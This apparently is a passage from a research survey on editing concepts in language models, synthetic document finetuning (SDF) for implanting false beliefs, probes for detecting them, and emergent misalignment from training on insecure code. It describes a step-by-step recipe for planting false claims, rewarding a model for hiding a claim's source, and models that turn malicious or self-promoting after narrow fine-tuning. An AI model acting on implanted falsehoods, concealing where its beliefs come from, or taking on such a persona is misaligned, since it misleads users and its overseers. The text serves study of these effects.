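Once Pluto is reclassified as a dwarf planet, a model should also stop assuming that it has the properties of a planet. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests this kind of consequence with everyday categories such as dogs, drinks and vehicles. Each edit changes only the category something belongs to, for example by making a cobra a kind of dog. The edited model then answers multiple-choice questions about its properties, such as whether a cobra barks.

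The dataset has 976 edits and 9,168 questions about properties. Powell and colleagues separated the properties that only the new category has, which should change, from those that the old and new categories share, which should stay. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They also gave 19 people similar questions, which began with an instruction to imagine the new category.

| | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME | New category in the prompt | People |
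|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Guessing would score about 25 percent. The unedited model scored lower on the properties that should change because it tended to choose the old answer. Fine-tuning raised that score only to the level of guessing, so it may have weakened the old properties without adding the new ones. ROME scored clearly higher than guessing. None of its edits mentioned barking, so the model must have used a link it already had between dogs and barking. This is better evidence that an edit carries through to its consequences than an old member leaving a category, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the right new property so often.

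The prompt barely beat ROME, even though it included the words "Imagine that". Much of the remaining shortfall therefore probably comes from this small model's reasoning rather than the editor. The high human score also shows that people agree on the answers to these questions, while such agreement is less certain for ConceptEdit's swaps.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, offer a possible reason why so many properties fail to follow. When language models are told that a category such as birds has a new property, they are more likely to extend it to things that both belong to the category and closely resemble it. An edit can tell a model that a cobra is a dog, but the model's representation of a cobra may still differ greatly from its representation of a dog. If so, changing the category label would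 be only part of what is needed for the model to infer that a cobra has a dog's properties.

A developer can also supply the missing links directly. In *CONKE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite each commonsense correction in more general terms and then produce new concrete cases from it. Adding these to MEMIT's edits made the models' later commonsense statements more plausible, as scored by another model. The corrections did not redefine any concepts, so this is only weak evidence that a model would adopt a new definition more fully if the edit included examples.

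### Redefining many concepts in one model

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, used ROME to apply ConceptEdit's changes one after another to Llama 2 (7 billion weights). These edits scored lower than the same number of fact edits and damaged the model's general abilities faster. After 100 redefinitions, the model scored zero on a two-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

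They trace the damage to the edited matrix's condition number, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A high number means that the matrix stretches some directions far more than others, so that small disturbances can have large effects. Repeated edits raised the largest value and barely changed the smallest. Their remedy, PRUNE, adds up all the edits and reduces any singular value s of the total that exceeds m, the largest one in the original matrix:

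new s = m + log(s/m)

The base of the logarithm is a setting. With base 2 and m = 10, a value of 80 would fall to 13.

| Concept edits | Efficacy, ROME | Instance Change, ROME | Efficacy, with PRUNE | Instance Change, with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.15 | 25 | 75.66 | 25 |
| 50 | 55.42 | 12 | 56.51 | 8 |
| 100 | 28.25 | 10 | 46.22 | 20 |
| 200 | 10.14 | −8.99 | 35.82 | 32 |

PRUNE preserved more of the new definitions, but its Instance Change was highest after 200 edits, when its efficacy was lowest. This supports the suspicion that a model can stop placing old members in a category for reasons other than a new definition.

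Ma and colleagues conclude that concepts are harder to edit than facts because they are more abstract. The length of the definitions may also contribute. Definitions in ConceptEdit average about 13 tokens, while most answers in the fact dataset zsRE have fewer than ten, and a longer answer has more tokens that later edits can disrupt. A fair comparison would use definitions and answers of similar length.

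A concept's place in the hierarchy may also affect how reliably it can be edited. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), the editor MEND changed the most specific items more reliably than the general ones in nearly every test. In biology, with 10,000 training items, its accuracy was 40.5 percent at the bottom of the hierarchy and 20.3 percent at the top. Wang and colleagues found only a slight advantage for the most specific concepts, though they made one edit at a time.

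Editing still works less well on concepts than on facts in somewhat newer models. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). ConceptEdit has only 452 concepts, so they must have redefined many of them repeatedly unless they extended the dataset. ROME and MEMIT scored zero on both facts and concepts. In Llama 3, AlphaEdit's reliability was 90.2 percent for facts and 70.1 percent for concepts, while their own method, MOSE, scored 98.9 and 78.6 percent. Their main results do not include Instance Change, so they don't show whether these models apply a new definition any better than the 2023 models did. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024 and are far smaller than current frontier systems.

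MOSE multiplies the edited matrix W by an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them:

W' = RW

This leaves the condition number unchanged. For any two keys, it also leaves the distance between their outputs unchanged:

‖W'k₁ − W'k₂‖ = ‖Wk₁ − Wk₂‖

That should help protect the arrangement of other concepts, but it also limits what an edit can do. Suppose k₁ is the key for "planet" and k₂ the key for "Pluto". With the keys held fixed, MOSE can't change the distance between that matrix's two outputs. Any change in how the model relates the two concepts would have to come from adding the rotated outputs to the rest of the residual stream, or from changes in other layers.

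## Can a model be trained to believe a new fact?

In Wang and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model could recite a new definition and still sort things by the old one. Each edit used a single short statement as its training text. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) replaces that statement with thousands of documents, all written as if the new claim were common knowledge. Researchers use SDF to study how a model would behave if it believed something, for example that nobody is testing it. The method can also target character. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* uses documents that describe a world in which Google's Gemini has the traits its trainers want.

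### Why one sentence is not enough

Fine-tuning works by next-token prediction, as pre-training does. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it lowers

−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training a model on the false sentence "Bakers bake cakes at 450°F" (the usual temperature is 350°F) makes "450" more probable after "Bakers bake cakes at". The training loss measures only how well the model predicts the sentence, not how it writes a program to control an oven or answers a question about burns in bakery kitchens. Any effect on those tasks depends on links the model already has between them and cake temperatures.

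The reversal curse has the same cause. A sentence that names Jennifer Lawrence and then her mother trains the model to produce the mother's name after the daughter's, but not the reverse. Akyürek and colleagues reduced the problem by adding reversed sentences.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) examines how a model retrieves a fact it learned in fine-tuning. One route uses task-specific attention mechanisms together with feed-forward networks in the last layers, which extract information about the entity. If part of the route is task-specific, a model that learns to retrieve a fact for one task may not be able to retrieve it for another.

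Rewording the sentence many times solves only part of the problem. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on 40,000 texts at a time and varied how many different prompts had generated them, so that the texts ranged from paraphrases of a single description of the claim to documents of many kinds. Diversity made little difference when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but a large difference when the model had to use the claim in a task or infer something from it. Plain explanatory text also did worse than documents, even with the same number of tokens.

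Training documents don't have to resemble the questions the model will later be asked. *A Fictional Q&A Dataset* (2025) found that training on invented documents reliably improved a model's answers to questions about the facts in them, although some results suggest the model may have relied partly on the general character of the texts.

### The SDF recipe

Slocum and colleagues' version of SDF has six steps:

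1. They describe the false claim in a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and some of its implications.
2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks.
3. For each type, it proposes ideas for particular documents.
4. It writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
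5. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
6. They fine-tune the model on the mixture, predicting the next token as in pre-training.

The universe context addresses a problem raised by Hase and colleagues, which is that some edits have unsettled consequences. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, for instance, the length of a year on Earth might change, or some other mechanism might preserve it. The context can specify which happens.

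Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. The researchers mask the tag, meaning they exclude it from the training loss, so the model reads it but never learns to write it. The model can then associate the documents' peculiarities with the tag, which users never type.

The fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it:

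W' = W + cBA

Here c is a fixed scale. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 64, which is used here, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they contain about 1 million. Rank-1 adapters did much worse after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes they implanted claims strongly. ROME's update also has rank 1, although it changes a single matrix and LoRA usually changes many. A low-rank update can evidently store a well-supported belief if the training text is rich enough.

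A full set of 40,000 documents contains about 20 million tokens and cost between $16 and $80 to generate, depending on the model used. Models usually came to believe the more plausible claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Belief in the least plausible claims kept strengthening with more documents.

To test which features of a document matter, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set of documents and had a model revise it in different ways. The documents implanted the claim much better when they agreed with the universe context and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less. In another test, it made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, so the training showed little sign of a careful reader's preference for a named expert over an anonymous page. Replacing technical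 language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. All these documents presented the claim as true, so the results don't show what happens when a document reports a claim and labels it false.

### Testing how deep a belief goes

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it in its activations the way it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false claims from four classes of plausibility, mostly one at a time, in the 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3.

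| Class | What the claim contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Nothing in the training text | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
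| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The researchers compared SDF with two other methods, prompting and weight editing. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim, making them as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which takes one short statement at a time, so they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and edited the model with each one.

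Three tests measured whether the model used the claim:

- Downstream tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after the model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F.
- Causal implications, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
- Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on how long ovens last, and that depends on how hot they run.

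A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true fact, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and SDF both did well on all but the egregious claims. AlphaEdit did badly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of the claim but not a coherent set of beliefs. This fits earlier evidence that such edits work only for particular wordings. However, AlphaEdit was not designed for many overlapping statements about one invented situation, and Slocum and colleagues tested no other weight editor in this comparison.

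The success of SDF is less surprising given that the universe context behind the documents includes implications of the claim. The model may have read some of the answers in training instead of working them out. Yet training also changed answers to quite distant questions. For example, a model trained on the inverse-cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The results for events after the knowledge cutoff are weaker evidence of SDF's effect, because the unedited model already leaned towards the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions these events hadn't happened.

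### Beliefs under pressure

The researchers put pressure on the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also showed it a text containing the claim and asked it to find what was wrong, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, and AlphaEdit failed here too. Models trained with SDF mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims. In the debates, they often tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the universe context.

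The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, since a model that drops a prompted claim when later told to use its own judgement may only be following the newer instruction. Still, the change shows that the old belief was available. With SDF, the same instruction lowered belief in the new fact only slightly.

Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce belief in implanted claims either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3, a model with 32 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before answering. They told it to examine the claim critically and lengthened its reasoning in four ways: asking for up to 30 steps, asking for deeper analysis, asking it to think for anywhere from five seconds to a working day, and forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice but still chose the implanted figure of 450°F. It rarely reversed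 a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

The longest reasoning in this test was 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suspect that reasoning training doesn't reward a model for questioning what it firmly believes. They also report some evidence that SDF works better in larger models and that it works even in models that know about the technique, but they leave open how well it will work in much more capable systems.

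### Using a law and then rejecting it

A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked for the error, the model could identify the law as false.

One explanation is that the model retains both laws. Its pre-training data included a great many texts with the inverse-square law, and training on 40,000 documents probably overrides that knowledge without erasing it, as Hase and colleagues proposed for edited facts. The model may then use the law from the recent documents when solving a physics problem but recall the older one when asked to find mistakes.

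The pattern doesn't require two conflicting beliefs, however. Suppose a passage makes five statements, and the model gives the inverse-cube law a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.99. With no hint of a mistake, it would use the law. If the prompt implies that exactly one statement is false, the probability that the law is the false one becomes

0.2 × 0.99⁴ / (0.2 × 0.99⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99³) ≈ 0.86

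A model with a single, steady degree of belief could therefore use the law in one conversation and reject it in the next. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask about gravity without hinting at an error, in wordings closer to an ordinary textbook than to the synthetic documents. The answer should change with the wording under the first explanation but not under the second.

In either case, the new law is less firmly fixed in the model than ordinary knowledge of physics. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims would be fragile. The probability that the untrained model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions explained about 60 percent of the variation in most of their measures. The model's rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted fragility less well.

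### What truth probes can and can't show

A model might learn to act on a claim without representing it as true. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on the 70-billion-weight model's activations for 200 general-knowledge questions to distinguish true answers from false ones. For both prompting and SDF, the probe classified the implanted false claim as true and the original fact as false in a high share of cases, except on the most egregious claims.

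This result counts slightly against the conclusion that prompted beliefs are shallow, because on this test prompting changed the representations as well as the answers. Smith and colleagues note that a prompt can alter what a model treats as true, and that finding out what a fine-tuned model believes is about as hard as finding out what a prompted one believes.

A stricter test looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The implanted true claims served as a control, because a probe that only detected whether a claim came from synthetic documents would misclassify them.

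The probe caught most of the false claims. It missed all of the SDF claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. By this measure, the most plausible implanted claims looked the same as real knowledge.

The model may still believe the claims that the probe caught, because a probe uses any difference that helps it classify statements. Similarly, a person can usually tell something they read last week from something they learned at school, without doubting either. Slocum and colleagues examined one of their probes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many simpler features. Besides features for truth and falsehood, the probe used one that responds to hypothetical scenarios and another that responds to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the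 probe may have been detecting surprise. A low probe score is better evidence of disbelief when the model also abandons the claim when challenged, as it did with some egregious claims.

If the probe misses a claim, that doesn't prove the model believes it either. The probe could find only differences along a single direction, and this experiment used a much smaller model than the behavioural tests did.

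### Do neighbouring beliefs move?

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online forum post, reports a more direct test of spread. It describes using SDF to implant three false claims in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights: incorrect instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that a calculation's result depends on where it is done. The test for each claim used 20 statements that the claim would make more likely and 20 negations of such statements. For example, if astronomers had found a dwarf planet, schools would be more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025.

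The author measured belief with a simple probe. Its direction w is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, and the probe turns an activation h into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

The table gives the average change in that number after training.

| False claim | Model | The claim | Likely consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
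| Cake baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Location-dependent maths | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Location-dependent maths | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The smaller model updated related beliefs more consistently, but it also changed unrelated ones. The larger model was more precise but often didn't update beliefs that followed from the new fact. Even when the change spread to related beliefs, it spread unevenly. A statement's negation should become less probable by as much as the statement becomes more probable, but for cake baking in the smaller model, statements rose by 0.27 and their negations fell by only 0.06.

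These results look worse than those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that claims affected a model's answers on tasks several steps away. But their main model was about nine times as large as the larger model here, and they judged written answers rather than activations. The neighbouring statements in the post also depend quite loosely on the claims. For example, a change in school curricula is not the first effect one would expect from a new dwarf planet.

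In the post's experiments, training on false claims also reduced the separation between true and false statements in general. On simple statements such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", the gap between the average scores for true and false statements in the 8-billion-weight model fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. After training on flight-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations, the gap was 0.88 and 0.89 respectively. The author attributes the drop to the falsehood of the claims, but training on maths problems also lowered the gap, to 0.75. Training on text unlike the model's usual material may be enough to cause the drop.

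### One model for any claim

SDF normally needs a separate training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They call this prompt-conditioned SDF. A language model generated about 10,000 false claims in 31 fields and documents written as if those claims were true. Each training example starts with a claim in the tag, masked as before, and continues with a document about that claim. The training mixture also includes true claims, so that the model does not learn to associate the tag with falsehood, and ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag.

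Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. An answer that includes "according to the provided facts" does not count. They tested claims that were not in the model's training data.

In Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, the belief rate on simple questions was 0.09 before training. It reached 0.65 after training on 100 claims, then rose by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in claims, to 0.86 after 10,000. The model seems to have learned something general about the tag, not just a list of claims. However, the test claims came from the same generator as the training claims. For claims from two public datasets, the belief rate was only about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and rose to about 0.6 after 4,000.

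On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the model came close to ordinary SDF for claims that didn't postdate its training. It did worse when a question assumed the true fact or a user pushed back. These results may not hold for larger models. A 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen acted on about 90 percent of the claims, but mostly by following the tag and saying so. The rate at which it acted on them without mentioning the prompt never rose above 20 percent.

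Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without mentioning where it came from. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but it also trained the model on the behavior those tests measured. They acknowledge that a model could earn the reward by hiding the source without believing the claim any more than before, so they looked for evidence inside the model.

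### Reading doubt from the activations

The Jacobian lens, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, translates a middle layer's activations into words. A small change in the activation h at a given layer causes some change in the model's final vector. The lens approximates this effect with a matrix J, fitted on a small sample of ordinary text, and then applies the model's own last step, which rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix U to give every token a score:

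scores = U · rescale(Jh)

The highest-scoring tokens indicate what the activation is pushing the model to output, even if the model never outputs it. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese, since Qwen uses both. If a model internally treats a claim as false, such words should appear.

Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 of these words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, respectively. A model trained by ordinary SDF on one claim averaged 0.006 for that claim but 0.324 for the claims implanted in other models, so it had not simply lost the ability to detect falsehoods. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results.

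It is less certain that the prompt-conditioned model believes the tagged claims. Training also reduced its reaction to false statements elsewhere in the system prompt. For a set of simple false statements without the tag, the original model averaged 1.74 falsity words, while the trained models averaged 0.31 to 0.34. The lack of falsity words for tagged claims could therefore partly reflect a weaker response to false statements in general. The lens also did not predict which claims would survive two rounds of objections in the prompt-conditioned model. The correlation was 0.03 before reinforcement learning and −0.37 after it.

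### Losing the sense of what is real

SDF can also change what a model believes exists. Sutradhar and Roger asked each model whether various things were real or fictional and measured the probability it gave to "real". Some were real, such as olivine and the Irrawaddy River. Others were inventions that no model could have encountered, such as "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". Separation is the average probability for the real things minus the average for the invented ones.

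| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

None of the training documents mentioned orrenite. Learning one false claim made the models more likely to accept unfamiliar names in general, while their confidence in real things stayed the same. Ordinary SDF reduced separation less for famous fiction such as Hogwarts, from 0.992 to 0.925.

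Sutradhar and Roger took this test from *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (2026), in which Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues call the effect reality drift. Nutter's team found larger changes in models trained on documents about an AI with a hidden tendency, such as promoting itself. In Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, this training raised the average probability that Harry Potter is real from 1 to 55 percent. The gap between real and made-up things fell from 87 to 31 percentage points. The training had moved the boundary of the model's concept of "real", although no document redefined the word.

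A linear probe also showed the gap narrowing in the same Qwen models, but mainly because real things scored as less real. Their score fell from 76 to 60 percent, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45 to 50. The forum post reported similar results for the 8-billion-weight Llama, with scores falling for true statements and hardly changing for false ones. Direct questions and probes both show the distinction weakening, but they differ on which side of it moves.

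When Nutter and colleagues added a masked tag to the Qwen documents, the probability the model gave to made-up things being real fell from 58.8 to 27.7 percent, but the model also showed the intended behaviour less. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag together with web pages, so their models may have drifted less than Nutter and colleagues' models.

Nutter and colleagues suspect that the timing of the training causes most of the damage. Researchers usually apply SDF to a finished model, after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the new training may interfere with what post-training taught. Their remedy, grafting, trains the adapter on the model as it was before post-training and then adds the resulting change to the finished model:

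grafted weights = finished weights + change learned on the earlier model

They compared the two approaches on five false claims, using the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen3. Decisiveness in the table measures how firmly the model prefers one option to another, from 0 if it chooses at random to 100 if it always chooses the same option.

| Model | Belief in the claims | General ability | Real minus made-up | Decisiveness |
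|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF on the finished model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting implanted the claims a little less strongly than SDF, but that doesn't explain why it did less harm, because SDF still did far more harm when it was stopped at a similar level of belief. Tests on checkpoints from OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, also suggest that the timing of training matters. An adapter trained before post-training preserved nearly all of the gap between real and made-up things in the final model. Adapters trained at any later stage reduced that gap by 23 to 30 percentage points, although they also produced the intended behaviour more strongly.

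Nutter and colleagues also trained one version of Qwen on the synthetic documents before giving it a reduced form of post-training. It came to believe in the companies and products invented in the documents, but rated other made-up things as real only 5 points more often than a comparison model trained without the documents. A model can therefore accept new things as real without becoming much more credulous about everything else. Grafting did not fully match this result, since it avoided only about a third of the drift that SDF on the finished model caused in the same experiment.

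## Does fine-tuning build new concepts or reuse old ones?

SDF can teach a model about invented companies and products, and it can also shift the model's existing sense of what is real. In both cases, training may have created new representations or only changed how the model uses old ones. The difference matters because restructuring can require new concepts. The Florentine Experimenters could not have reached modern physics by using "degree of heat" more often or in new places, because modern physics needs two concepts where they had one.

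### Comparing a model before and after

Model diffing is the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. The simplest method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

This difference is a single vector that may mix many changes. Linear probes can test for one change at a time, such as whether a piece of information is still readable after training, but researchers have to know in advance what to look for.

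A sparse autoencoder searches more widely. This small, separate network learns a long list of features, each with its own direction d, and rebuilds any activation vector from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, and each f is a feature's strength, which is usually zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from few features. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) cautions that the results can vary between training runs and do not break the activations down completely.

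A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. Each feature has one strength but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction in the original model has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

To find out whether a model actually uses a direction, researchers add it or remove it and watch the output. Adding a multiple of the direction is called steering. To remove a direction u of length 1, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

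h' = h − (h · u)u

In the two-neuron model described earlier, "planet" was (0.6, 0.8) and "metal" was (0.8, −0.6). Activations of (7, 1) give both concepts a score of 5. Removing "planet" leaves (4, −3), which scores 0 for "planet" and still 5 for "metal".

### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings. In one version, nearly all the training tasks were to count the letter a, and only one in a thousand was to count b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

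The model did take this shortcut, since it counted b well only in strings where the pattern held. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from its activations, and after the researchers removed just 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper, because it changes the output of an old ability but leaves the ability in place.

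They found something similar in small language models that write children's stories. They trained the models to write stories with plot twists and then fine-tuned them to stop. When they reversed the fine-tuning, the share of one model's stories with twists rose from 12 to 56 percent in 30 steps. For a model that had never seen twists in pre-training, the share rose from 12 to 31 percent.

Fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation rather than adding a wrapper. When b was more common in pre-training and some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern, the model learned to count b properly. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, also changed the computation more.

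Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for reuse in a real language model, LLaMA, with 7 billion weights. The task was to remember which of seven boxes held an object. They identified a circuit of 72 attention heads (units of the attention mechanism) that could do the task as well as the whole model. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy from 66 to 82 percent. In the two arithmetic-tuned models, the same 72 heads on their own scored 73 and 72 percent, while random sets of heads scored about zero. Most of the improved ability therefore still came from the original circuit.

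When the researchers searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, however, they found circuits of 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. Fine-tuning had strengthened the old mechanism and added other heads to it. Since the added heads existed before fine-tuning, this is evidence of new connections more than of new concepts.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes, an effect called emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to a wider set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared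 when the same code was presented as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To explain it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's pre-training data. They then narrowed down its 2.1 million features in three steps:

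1. They ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers while the text stayed coherent.
3. They read the texts that activated these ten features most.

The most powerful feature, named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the behaviour. The rise in this feature separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. The feature also rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before any malicious answers appeared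 in tests.

Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned many kinds of character in pre-training. Strengthening a malicious one lowers the training loss because it makes bad advice about cars more probable, but the same character also has opinions about dictators, even if the training data never mentions them. This works through an association the model already had, and it fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that a model may simulate many authors.

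The effect was also easy to reverse. Training on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced malicious answers to 0.1 percent. The same amount of training on good health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code. The health training seems to have removed the character but only part of the narrow habit.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. Erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got a similar amount of misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

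### Was the persona there before?

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training data because they expected the important features to form during pre-training. The autoencoder could therefore describe the fine-tuned model only in terms of features that already existed. If fine-tuning had also created a new feature, the autoencoder would probably have missed it or expressed it as a mixture of old ones.

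Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security made 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions malicious. Steering the largest model with one feature made 62 percent of its answers to such questions malicious, without any harmful training. Features chosen at random from the same lists almost never had such an effect, so the result isn't a side effect of steering in general.

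But a feature that can cause a behaviour isn't necessarily the one that fine-tuning used. In two of the models, subtracting the feature that most strongly produced malicious answers did not reliably remove the behaviour from the fine-tuned versions. How much a feature increased during fine-tuning also didn't predict how strongly steering it could affect the model's behaviour.

Nadaf's test is more direct because he extracted the persona before any harmful training. He gave the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 the same answer to read twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since only the description changed, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. From many such pairs, he computed four directions for each of four subjects, including code and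 sports. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

He then fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data while removing these directions from its activations at every step.

| Test | Malicious answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

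Removing an equal number of random directions made no difference, which is good evidence that the fine-tuned behaviour depends on directions the model already had. However, removing those existing directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the zero may be partly due to failed training. All the results come from one model, which had already been through post-training, so Nadaf can't say whether the persona came from pre-training.

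The timing also points to reuse, since one training step is hardly enough to build a concept. Nadaf measured how far the first step would shift the model's preference towards malicious answers. Insecure code shifted it slightly more than the same code framed as educational, and these early measurements predicted much of the later change. But a first step on harmless conversation shifted the preference even more than one on insecure code, so the measurement doesn't isolate a malicious persona. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code were no more malicious than those trained on the educational version.

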